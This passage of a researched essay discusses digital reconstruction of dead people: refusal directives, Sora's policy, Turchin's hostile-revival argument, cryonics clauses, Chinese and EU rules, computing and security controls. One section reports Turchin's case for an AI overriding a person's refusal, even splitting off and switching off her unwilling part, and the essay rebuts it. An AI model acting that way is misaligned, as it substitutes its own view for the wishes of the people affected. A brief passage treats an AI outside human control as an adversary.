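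Shi and DiFranzo read only public pages and didn't open accounts or send takedown requests, so some services may handle refusals better than their websites suggest. One person did most of the coding, and nobody tested whether a second coder would agree. Leaving out the 20 services they were least sure about made little difference, as consent information was still thin in 64 of the other 73.

The sister in this example isn't a customer, so the public pages may be all she can see. Shi and DiFranzo propose that services accept objections from people like her, preserve the disputed material, state what authorizes the bot and explain their decision. They wouldn't give every objector a veto. A directive would help in such a review because it would show what the mother herself wanted.

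### OpenAI's policy on the dead

OpenAI had to publicly set a policy on depicting dead people. It released a video model and app on September 30, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Users were soon sharing videos of Michael Jackson doing stand-up comedy and Stephen Hawking doing tricks in his wheelchair. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) reports that living public figures could opt out. OpenAI said the estate or authorised representative of someone "recently deceased" could ask it not to use that person's likeness in the app's "cameos", but it didn't say how recent the death had to be.

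Later in October, OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter Bernice complained. King had died 57 years earlier, so OpenAI was by then willing to act for people who had not died recently. In a joint statement with King's estate, reported by Fortune (2025), OpenAI said that there were free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control their likeness.

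Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reports that OpenAI cracked down on videos of public figures only after an outcry from estates and an actors' union. A private person's family would struggle to cause such an outcry, and OpenAI wrote its policy for public figures. The policy also relied on families and estates to ask that a dead person not be depicted, so the person's own refusal would have counted only if they passed it on.

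The policy didn't last long. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the app, and Sora has been unavailable since April 26. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the app may return. If it does, OpenAI could set different rules, because the old ones were its own choice.

### Would refusal leave only the hostile revivers?

Such a wish could backfire if nearly every well-meaning builder obeys it. Turchin argues that a woman who refuses revival because she fears an evil AI "paradoxically only increases her chances" of ending up with one, because kind AIs would respect her refusal and leave her dead, while a hostile AI would ignore it.

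In the main example used earlier, the chance of a good revival (g) is 5% and the chance of a hostile one (h) is 0.1%. Treating the two as separate outcomes,

Hostile share of revivals = h ÷ (g + h) = 0.1 ÷ 5.1 ≈ 2%

If the refusal stops 98% of the good revivals, g falls to 0.1% and the hostile share rises to half.

| Good revivals prevented | Chance of good revival | Chance of hostile revival | Hostile share |
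|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Half | 2.5% | 0.1% | 4% |
| 98% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| All | 0% | 0.1% | 100% |

Her chance of a hostile revival is 0.1% in every row. A "no salespeople" sign on a front door works the same way. Honest salespeople stay away and crooks ignore it, so a larger share of the people who knock are crooks, but no more crooks come than before.

In the 98% case, refusing still lowers her chance of a good revival by 4.9 percentage points and doesn't protect her from a hostile one. If she would have welcomed a good revival, refusing is a bad choice however terrible a hostile one would be. But she loses nothing she valued if she wouldn't want anyone to revive her, however kind they were.

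The hostile share would matter to her if she woke up and didn't know who had revived her. She could be 98% confident that it was someone kind if she had not refused revival, but only 50% confident if she had. The refusal would give her more reason to be afraid on waking, but it would also make her much less likely to wake.

### What Turchin assumes about observers

Turchin's argument that refusing revival increases a person's danger depends on a further claim about where she can expect to find herself after death. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures. If she doesn't refuse, a kind agent revives her in 50, a hostile one revives her in one, and she stays dead in 949. If she refuses, a kind agent revives her in one, a hostile one still revives her in one, and she stays dead in 998.

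If all the futures are counted, her risk is 1 in 1,000 both times. It rises, from 1 in 51 to 1 in 2, only if Turchin leaves out the futures in which she stays dead, on the grounds that nobody can find herself in them. He also needs at least one future with a revival to be real, which his multiverse would supply. On this view she can change the mix of revivals but can't choose to stay dead.

But Turchin's own paper gives a reason to count the other futures. He uses "measure" for the share of all possible observers who are a particular person, and notes that many authors treat a very large fall in someone's measure as death. Her refusal cuts the number of futures that contain her from 51 to 2. If a fall in measure can count as death, the main effect of her refusal is to leave her dead, as she asked. Someone who rejects the multiverse has even less reason to ignore the futures in which nobody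 revives her.

A woman who accepts Turchin's assumptions has another reason to hesitate to refuse reconstruction. An AI that strictly obeyed her refusal couldn't include her in Turchin's plan to rescue the victims of hostile AIs. She could write an exception for rescue into the directive.

### Stolen reconstructions

The examples so far have assumed that a refusal leaves h unchanged. But a well-meaning reconstruction creates a file that someone hostile could steal, and the thief would not need to find the woman's traces or know how to turn them into a mind.

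Take the 0.1% as the chance that a hostile agent rebuilds her from her records, and suppose that a kind reconstruction has a 1% chance of theft by someone hostile. For small probabilities, the total is roughly

P(hostile revival) ≈ P(hostile agent rebuilds her) + P(kind reconstruction) × P(theft)

Without a refusal: 0.1% + (5% × 1%) = 0.15%

With 98% fewer kind reconstructions: 0.1% + (0.1% × 1%) = 0.101%

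The refusal now lowers her risk of hostile revival by about a third. That is still a reduction of only 0.049 percentage points, while her chance of a good revival falls by 4.9 points. By the earlier formula, refusing is therefore worthwhile only if a hostile revival is more than 100 times as bad as a good one is good. If the chance of theft were 10%, the threshold would fall to 10 times.

These numbers are invented, but theft is a reasonable worry, as the leak of Meta's first Llama model shows. A commenter on *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?* imagined digital copies of preserved brains leaking in the same way. In that scenario, children use the copies to learn how to run simulations, other people test poker bots on them, and search companies make them read every page on the internet to rank the results. Users like these could mistreat a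 copy simply because they don't care what it feels, even if they don't hate the person.

Like deletion, a refusal might protect the woman without reducing the number of victims, because a thief who doesn't care whose mind they run could take someone else's file.

A directive could also raise h if it became public. Someone could use a list of people who dread reconstruction to blackmail them or torment their families. A registry could reduce this risk by letting companies check one name at a time instead of publishing the list.

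### Setting conditions

Someone who would accept a benevolent revival could set conditions instead of refusing outright. The forum post that prompted the poker-bot comment proposed an "out-clause" for people who preserve their brains. Before being preserved, they would list the circumstances in which the organisation should end their preservation, such as the approach of a hostile AI or of a malevolent dictator's army about to take over the world.

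Under an out-clause, the organisation destroys the brain while it still has custody, so the clause works as a delayed form of deletion. This is an advantage over an ordinary directive because no hostile agent has to obey it, but it relies on the organisation noticing the danger in time. The post suggests destroying the brain at early warning signs, or once the chance of a terrible future passes a limit the person had set.

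Commenters raised several problems:

- An AI might take control too quickly for anyone to react.
- The organisation might misread the instructions, or exploit vague wording corruptly.
- A new law might forbid it to end a preservation.
- After thousands of years, nobody might be able to read the instructions.
- The person can't foresee what might make a frightening future worth living in.

The last problem also affects any instruction written long before it applies. One commenter recommended asking for a delay instead of destruction, so that a preserved person could wait for a bad period to end. This would suit someone who feared waking during a famine, but it could be disastrous for someone who feared a hostile AI, because her brain would still exist when the AI arrived.

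Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, makes no firm promise to follow its members' choices. Its *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement Addendum* lets them choose whether to preserve the whole body or only the head, and what should happen if an accident destroys the brain. They can also name people for Alcor to contact if their preservation is in danger. But the form has no section for saying when, by whom or under what conditions they want to be revived.

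Alcor says in its *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership* that it will make a good-faith effort to follow the choices on the form, but it keeps "sole and absolute discretion" over whether it does. If it can no longer look after someone, it may pass the body to another organisation with different policies, and it doesn't guarantee that organisation's good faith. Members also agree not to sign other documents that contradict the agreement or might hinder their preservation. A member who wrote an out-clause into her will without Alcor's approval could therefore be breaking her contract.

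Alcor has practical reasons to keep this freedom. It can't know what technology or law will allow in a century, and an inflexible promise might force it to do something the member would have hated. But someone who fears hostile revival would be relying on the judgment of staff who haven't been born yet.

The wording of a condition matters too. Biostasis' *Radical life extension and information-theoretic death* discusses asking to be revived only if the risk of information-theoretic death would be lower after revival than in storage. This would protect someone whose main fear is permanent death, but a hostile AI could easily meet the condition by keeping many backups of a woman so that it could torture her for ever. To guard against that, she would need to set different conditions, such as the power to end the revival herself and a ban on copying her without her agreement.

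She could attach conditions like these to reconstruction from records too. Kind builders could then reconstruct her once they had met the conditions, so she would give up less of her chance of a good revival than if she refused completely. But she would have to trust the builders to judge whether they had met her conditions. And because no single organisation holds all her records, nobody could destroy them all in an emergency.

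### Should a kind AI take refusal literally?

Turchin describes two ways to respect a person's refusal. An AI could avoid creating minds that would not want resurrection, or people who object to being simulated could appear in other people's simulated lives as non-player characters without consciousness. But he then argues that an AI should probably not take a refusal literally, because refusing raises the share of a person's revivals that are hostile. The AI should instead work out what the person would have wanted had she known this.

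People sometimes refuse things because of a factual mistake. If a woman rejected revival only because she thought it would be painful, and it turned out to be painless, a kind builder would have some reason to think her instruction no longer reflected what she wanted. A refusal written during severe depression may also be poor evidence of a person's settled wishes.

Turchin's case is different because the information he would add is disputed. She would have no reason to think hostile revival had become more likely unless she accepted his assumptions about observers. A builder who overrides her on those grounds replaces her philosophical view with the builder's own. Doctors who think a patient has misunderstood something can explain it and let the patient decide. Nobody can do that with the dead woman without first reconstructing her, which she refused.

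For extreme cases, where part of a person wants to live and part wants to disappear, Turchin suggests splitting the person into two personalities and switching off the one that wants to disappear. This guarantees a survivor who is happy to be alive, but a builder could do the same to almost anyone who refused revival, because nearly everyone has some wish to live. The procedure removes the objector and then treats the remaining personality's agreement as consent. If the personality that is switched off is conscious, the builder has also created a mind in order to end it.

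Overriding refusals would also weaken the protection against theft, because it would recreate files that could then be stolen. And it would give companies an excuse. A bot maker could say that a dead woman would surely have agreed if she had seen how much the product comforted her children.

Brod also reinterpreted Kafka's wishes when he defended publishing the papers. He argued that he had told Kafka he would not burn them, and Kafka had left them to him anyway. Someone writing a directive can leave less room for this by dating it, cancelling earlier versions and choosing an executor who has agreed to carry it out. She can also explain her reasons. If she writes that she has considered the argument about hostile AIs and still refuses to be reconstructed, a well-meaning builder can't assume she would have changed her mind on hearing it.

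## Who could control the ability to reconstruct people?

Deletion and directives help only people who think of them in time. A man who died in 1995 left letters, photographs and perhaps some home videos, but he could hardly have refused a kind of reconstruction he had never heard of. Controls on who can reconstruct people would also protect him and anyone alive today who never writes a directive.

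Britain dealt with grave robbing by controlling the people who wanted bodies. Cunneen and colleagues see the Anatomy Act of 1832 as the pivotal reform. The act licensed anatomists, created inspectors and gave medical schools a legal supply of corpses, so grave robbing was no longer worthwhile. Much of that supply came from people who died in workhouses with nobody to claim them. Their right to object in advance was little use to someone dying alone. The reform protected most of the dead by using the bodies of the poorest, and control over reconstruction could go wrong in a similar way.

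There are five points at which such control could act:

| Control point | Measure | Closest existing rule | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services that sell imitation bots | Consent checks, inspection, a procedure for retiring bots | EU AI Act; China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | No check for the dead person's refusal |
| Developers of general models | Refusing to imitate private people without consent | Companies' own policies | Anyone can download an open model |
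| Holders of large archives | Limits on bulk sales and sharing | US rule on bulk data transfers to certain countries | Messages are not a category it covers |
| Owners of computing power | Checks on customers and large jobs | EU threshold for large models; US chip export controls | They concern training and chip sales, not whose mind a computer runs |
| Keepers of finished person-models | Strong security, then deletion | Data security law | It mostly protects the living |

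### Imitation bots as high-risk AI

While the European Union was still debating its AI Act, Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska argued in *Digital immortality: balancing innovation with responsibility* that the law should class the whole digital afterlife industry as high-risk. She and her Cambridge colleague Tomasz Hollanek wanted regulators to monitor the services and set safety standards rather than ban them. They also wanted companies to serve only adults and to get consent from both the person whose data they use and the person who will talk to the bot.

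The final Act did not adopt the idea. Its list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, but not imitation bots. The European Commission can add uses within the listed areas, but a new area would need new legislation. Some bots might still qualify for other reasons. For example, a video bot that reads a widow's mood from her face could count as emotion recognition, which is on the list.

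The provider of a high-risk system has to reduce its risks, keep logs, allow human oversight, protect it against attack and usually register it in an EU database. Regulators would then know who sells imitation bots, and the bots would be harder to steal. But these duties don't include asking the person imitated for consent. A company could meet all of them while selling a bot of a woman who had refused in writing, so lawmakers would have to add a consent check.

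The duties for most imitation bots are lighter. Providers must make sure that users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic output so that software can detect it. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers image, audio or video content that resembles "existing persons", and it is unclear whether this includes dead people. Someone who builds a bot at home for their own use has none of these duties.

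The Act also bans AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people. A bot that used a dead man's voice to talk his widow into a ruinous investment might break this ban because of the harm to her savings, but the ban wouldn't protect his wishes. Cunneen and colleagues conclude that the Act gives the dead no rights.

According to Spitale and Germani, Nora Freya Lindemann would regulate griefbots more strictly, as experimental therapeutic devices whose makers must prove them safe and effective before wide use. European law decides what counts as a medical device partly by the purpose its maker claims for it, so a company might avoid this requirement by selling its bot as a memorial. A clinical trial could also show that a bot helps a widow without anyone asking whether her husband would have objected to it.

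### China's rules

China has gone further in regulating the services themselves, with rules on human-like AI that took effect on July 15, 2026. The rules cover services that imitate a natural person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). A bot that talks to a widow every evening as her husband fits that description, although none of the 32 articles mentions the dead.

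The rules mainly protect users. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that providers must detect emotional distress, intervene in a crisis and, after two hours of continuous use, remind people how long they have been talking. Providers may not offer virtual relatives to minors, so a bereaved 12-year-old can't have a bot of her mother. Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* reports that a draft from December 2025 would also have barred services that simulate older users' relatives. The final version only requires providers to offer older users guidance, warnings and prompt help.

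In a case from April, the Chinese company Super Brain built an avatar of a man who had died in a car accident, and his elderly mother talked to it on a video call believing that it was him. The company's founder called this a "well-intentioned lie" and said that the company always gets the family's consent, according to The Straits Times' *China seeks to rein in risks from AI ‘digital humans’*. Under the July rules, providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI, so the lie would probably now be illegal, but the avatar would be legal if the company told her what it was.

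Providers must assess the safety of their services and report to provincial regulators before launch, and again when a service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that providers have done this. The largest fine, 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), applies only when a violation harms someone's life or health, but regulators can also order a service to stop. In *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Latham & Watkins considers it unlikely that the rules apply to providers based abroad.

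The Straits Times' *‘Like my lover’* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent announced before the rules' deadline that they were suspending custom companions on their main AI apps. Users posted farewells to AI partners they had talked to for years. This is good evidence that a state can close down a popular kind of bot at big domestic companies, but it doesn't show whether a state can stop people from running bots on their own computers.

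A second set of Chinese rules, on "digital humans", comes closer to protecting the person imitated. The regulator published a draft in April 2026, and Chen Bing (陈兵, 2026) was still urging its adoption in August in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*. The lawyer Huang Chunlin (黄春林) explains in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议* that anyone who uses a person's sensitive data to model them would need that person's separate consent. The avatar would also have to carry a visible "digital human" label the whole time it was on screen.

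How a consent rule would affect the dead depends on who can consent. If only the person being recreated can consent, a bot of anyone who died without agreeing would be illegal, which would protect even the man who died in 1995. If relatives can consent, as Super Brain assumes, a son could approve a bot of his mother even if she had refused.

### Retiring a bot

Consent to the creation of a bot doesn't settle what happens to it years later. In their 2024 paper on griefbots, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska imagine a parent who secretly pays for a 20-year subscription to a bot of themselves, as a gift to their adult children. One of the children finds the bot's messages exhausting but can't stop them, because the contract was with the parent. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska want services to have dignified procedures for retiring bots. Shi and DiFranzo also want the record of who authorised a bot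 to stay with it as it passes to new owners, models and audiences.

When a company retires a bot, someone who fears hostile revival needs the model destroyed too, because a model the company keeps could still be stolen or sold. China's July rules require a company to tell users before it closes a service, and let them delete their chats, but don't require it to destroy the model of the person. The draft on digital humans comes closer to such a requirement. CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) says that a provider that finds a serious risk would have to stop the service at once, deregister the virtual human and eliminate its effects. It would matter a great deal whether that includes erasing the underlying model.

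### Why developers' rules leak

Most small services depend on a general model that another company built, so one developer can shut many of them down at once by refusing access. Spitale and Germani recount that OpenAI cut off Project December, the website Joshua Barbeau used, from its GPT-3 model over concern about bots that mimic real people without explicit consent. But Project December switched to its own models and still offers to "simulate the dead" for a small fee.

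Mourners may not need a specialised service to reconstruct someone. As Morris and Brubaker note, OpenAI released a tool in November 2023 that lets people build custom AI agents without writing code. A developer can forbid customers from imitating private people with such a tool, but can't easily tell whether the "Margaret" in someone's instructions is a dead aunt or a character in a novel.

The largest gap in control is open models, which people can download and run on their own machines. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. With that lag, even if every closed developer refused a type of reconstruction from the day it became possible, people could expect an open model capable of it about four months later. Such a delay can give defenders time to fix a security flaw, but it offers little protection to people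 whose traces can survive for centuries.

Imitation bots don't need the best models. The model in Guo's experiment was small enough to run on a good home computer. It is also practically impossible to withdraw an open model once it is public, as the leak of Meta's Llama showed. Provider rules still stop people who wouldn't set up their own model, probably including most grieving relatives.

### Archives and computing power

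Anyone reconstructing a person also needs records about them. In 2025 the United States began restricting transfers of Americans' bulk personal data to China, Russia and four other countries. The rule covers genomes, face and voice data, precise locations, and health and financial records. It has no category for emails or messages, which would be more useful for rebuilding a mind.

Archives can change hands when a company fails. After 23andMe went bankrupt, a nonprofit led by its co-founder bought the business, with its customers' genetic data, for $305 million. A stricter law could require the buyer of such an archive to keep the original owner's promises, and could forbid using the archive to model individuals. This would protect people who had died without leaving instructions, but only while the archive's owner obeyed the law.

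Computing power looks easier to control because it depends on physical objects. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues point out that regulators can detect and count advanced chips, and that very few companies can make them. Whether this would help depends on how much computing a conscious reconstruction needs, and estimates for the human brain differ enormously:

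| Estimate | Operations per second | Nvidia H100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Carlsmith (2020), enough to match the brain's abilities | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), simulating neurons' spikes | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), simulating their electrical behaviour in detail | 10²² | 10 million |

Carlsmith estimated the computing power needed to do the tasks a brain does, which might not be enough for consciousness. If the lowest figure is right, a criminal could run a person at home, but if the highest is right, only a state or a giant company could run even one, and it would need power stations that everyone would notice.

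Existing computing thresholds for AI would probably not cover a reconstructed mind. The EU presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This total doesn't include the operations used to run the model. Even if it did, a mind that needs 10¹⁵ operations a second could run for over 300 years before reaching it. A cloud company could check the identity of customers who rent many chips, but it often can't see what their programs do.

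This protection would also weaken over time. Suppose the cost of computing halves every two and a half years. After about 23 halvings, or 58 years, a job that needs 10 million chips today would cost only as much as one chip does now. Physical limits may stop the trend earlier, but someone who fears revival in 500 years can't count on that.

### Guarding a finished model

How easily a thief could steal a finished person-model depends partly on its file size. Turchin guesses that a mind would take up 10¹⁵ bytes. Copying that much data over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three months, which gives a watchful company time to notice. An imitation bot may consist of a standard model plus a 50-megabyte personal add-on, which could be copied in less than half a second.

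The strongest security now planned for AI is meant for the largest general models. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation described five levels of protection for model weights, and thought the highest, meant to withstand the most capable states, was still years away. A small griefbot company will not get near that level. It could do more good by storing less itself, for example by keeping the add-on only on the family's encrypted device.

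### Legal protection for conscious reconstructions

All these measures are meant to prevent a reconstruction or keep it from people who would misuse it. If a reconstruction were conscious, the law could also protect it directly.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman argue that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. They add that consent may not be enough, because a builder could engineer a mind to agree, or copy one unusually compliant mind to create a huge exploited workforce. The same worry applies to Turchin's idea of switching off the part of a person that doesn't want revival.

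Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014) explains that ordinary protections would fall short because anyone with access to the computer could erase, alter or secretly copy the mind running on it. For an emulation, software security is therefore the same as personal security. Sandberg suggests treating an emulation as if it had the same mental properties as the original brain until we know better.

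A law based on these ideas would have to make it a crime to torment a conscious reconstruction, or to copy, edit or run one without its consent. It would also have to let someone go to court on its behalf. Legislatures can protect beings that aren't legal persons, as they do with animal cruelty laws. But no such law covers software, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

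The law would be harder to enforce than to write, because there is no agreed test for consciousness. A bot imitating a man who feared death may produce pleas not to be switched off even if it is not conscious. Protecting every program that produces such pleas might prevent a family from retiring a chatbot that feels nothing, while requiring proof of consciousness might leave a conscious mind unprotected.

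Speed is another problem. If someone runs a mind at 1,000 times normal speed, as in Story's example, an investigation that takes a month lasts 83 years for the victim. Inspectors would need the power to pause a program before any dispute about it is settled. They would also have to find it, perhaps on an encrypted computer in a private house, which means either accepting that some abuse will go undetected or searching homes on an alarming scale.

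The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a global moratorium, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. It would spare regulators from judging individual minds, but almost every country would need to take part, and someone might still create consciousness by accident.

### Four adversaries

How well any of this works depends on who wants to do the reconstructing.

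| Measure | Careless company | Criminal | Hostile state | AI outside human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for bot services | Good, if someone inspects | Poor | None | None |
| Developers' refusals | Good | Poor, because of open models | Poor | None |
| Archive security and sales limits | Good | Fair | Poor for records held in that state | Doubtful |
| Computing controls | Good | Good only if a mind needs many chips | Fair while it must import chips | Doubtful |
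| Security for person-models | Good | Fair | Poor | Doubtful |
| Legal protection for digital minds | Good, if someone can detect abuse | Some deterrence | None without outside pressure | None |

Rules for reconstruction services could prevent many bad reconstructions, even if they never stopped a determined enemy. A careless company would have reason to follow them, because it could lose its licence or its customers, and its staff might reveal what it had done. Such companies are also a likely source of harm, if people are right that botched or indifferent revivals are more probable than sadistic ones.

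A criminal can run an open model at home and ignore every rule about consent. But the criminal still has to obtain someone's records or a finished model of that person, so security matters more here than licensing.

A hostile state can order companies in its territory to hand over records and can exempt itself from its own laws. Even the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Other countries could refuse to sell chips to a hostile state and might detect a very large data centre from its power use, but they would have little chance of detecting a single chip in a prison.

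Fines would not deter an AI outside human control. Separate, well-guarded archives and data centres might slow it down, but an AI able to rebuild people could well be able to break into them. The useful controls are those that prevent people from losing control of such an AI, and these are not specific to hostile revival.

### When the controller is the abuser

A body powerful enough to stop these adversaries could become an adversary itself. Beijing is testing a scheme that gives identity documents to AI characters, including a virtual singer called Yuri. UA.News' *AI characters in China are receiving their own identification documents* reports that this could help link each character to whoever is responsible for it, and that experts fear mandatory registration would give the state more control over what people do online. Similarly, a register of person-models that helps inspectors find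 an abused reconstruction could also let a later government find every reconstruction of a dissident.

Registers have stayed in use after the governments that made them lost power. Dutch officials built up the country's records in peacetime for ordinary administration. The German occupiers then used Amsterdam's population register to find Jews, so members of the Dutch resistance set fire to it in 1943.

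One precaution is to give the controller the power to forbid reconstructions but not to hold any itself. An agency that only licenses and inspects would have no reconstructed people to torment, although its inspectors would know where to find some. It could still abuse its power by banning revivals for its opponents and allowing them for its friends.

Anyone who has to store person-models can divide the key that unlocks each one. Suppose five organisations each hold a share of the key, any three shares unlock the model, and each organisation has a 10% chance of becoming corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that at least three become corrupt is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single keeper. Five agencies of the same government would not be independent, so the holders would have to be in different countries.

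The number of shares required could depend on what the person feared. If opening the file takes all five, the chance that every holder is corrupt falls to one in 100,000, and any holder can make the file permanently unreadable by destroying their share. But if each holder also has a 10% chance of losing their share by accident, there is a 41% chance that nobody can ever open the file. That risk would be unacceptable to someone who hopes for revival, though someone who dreads it might ask for more holders.
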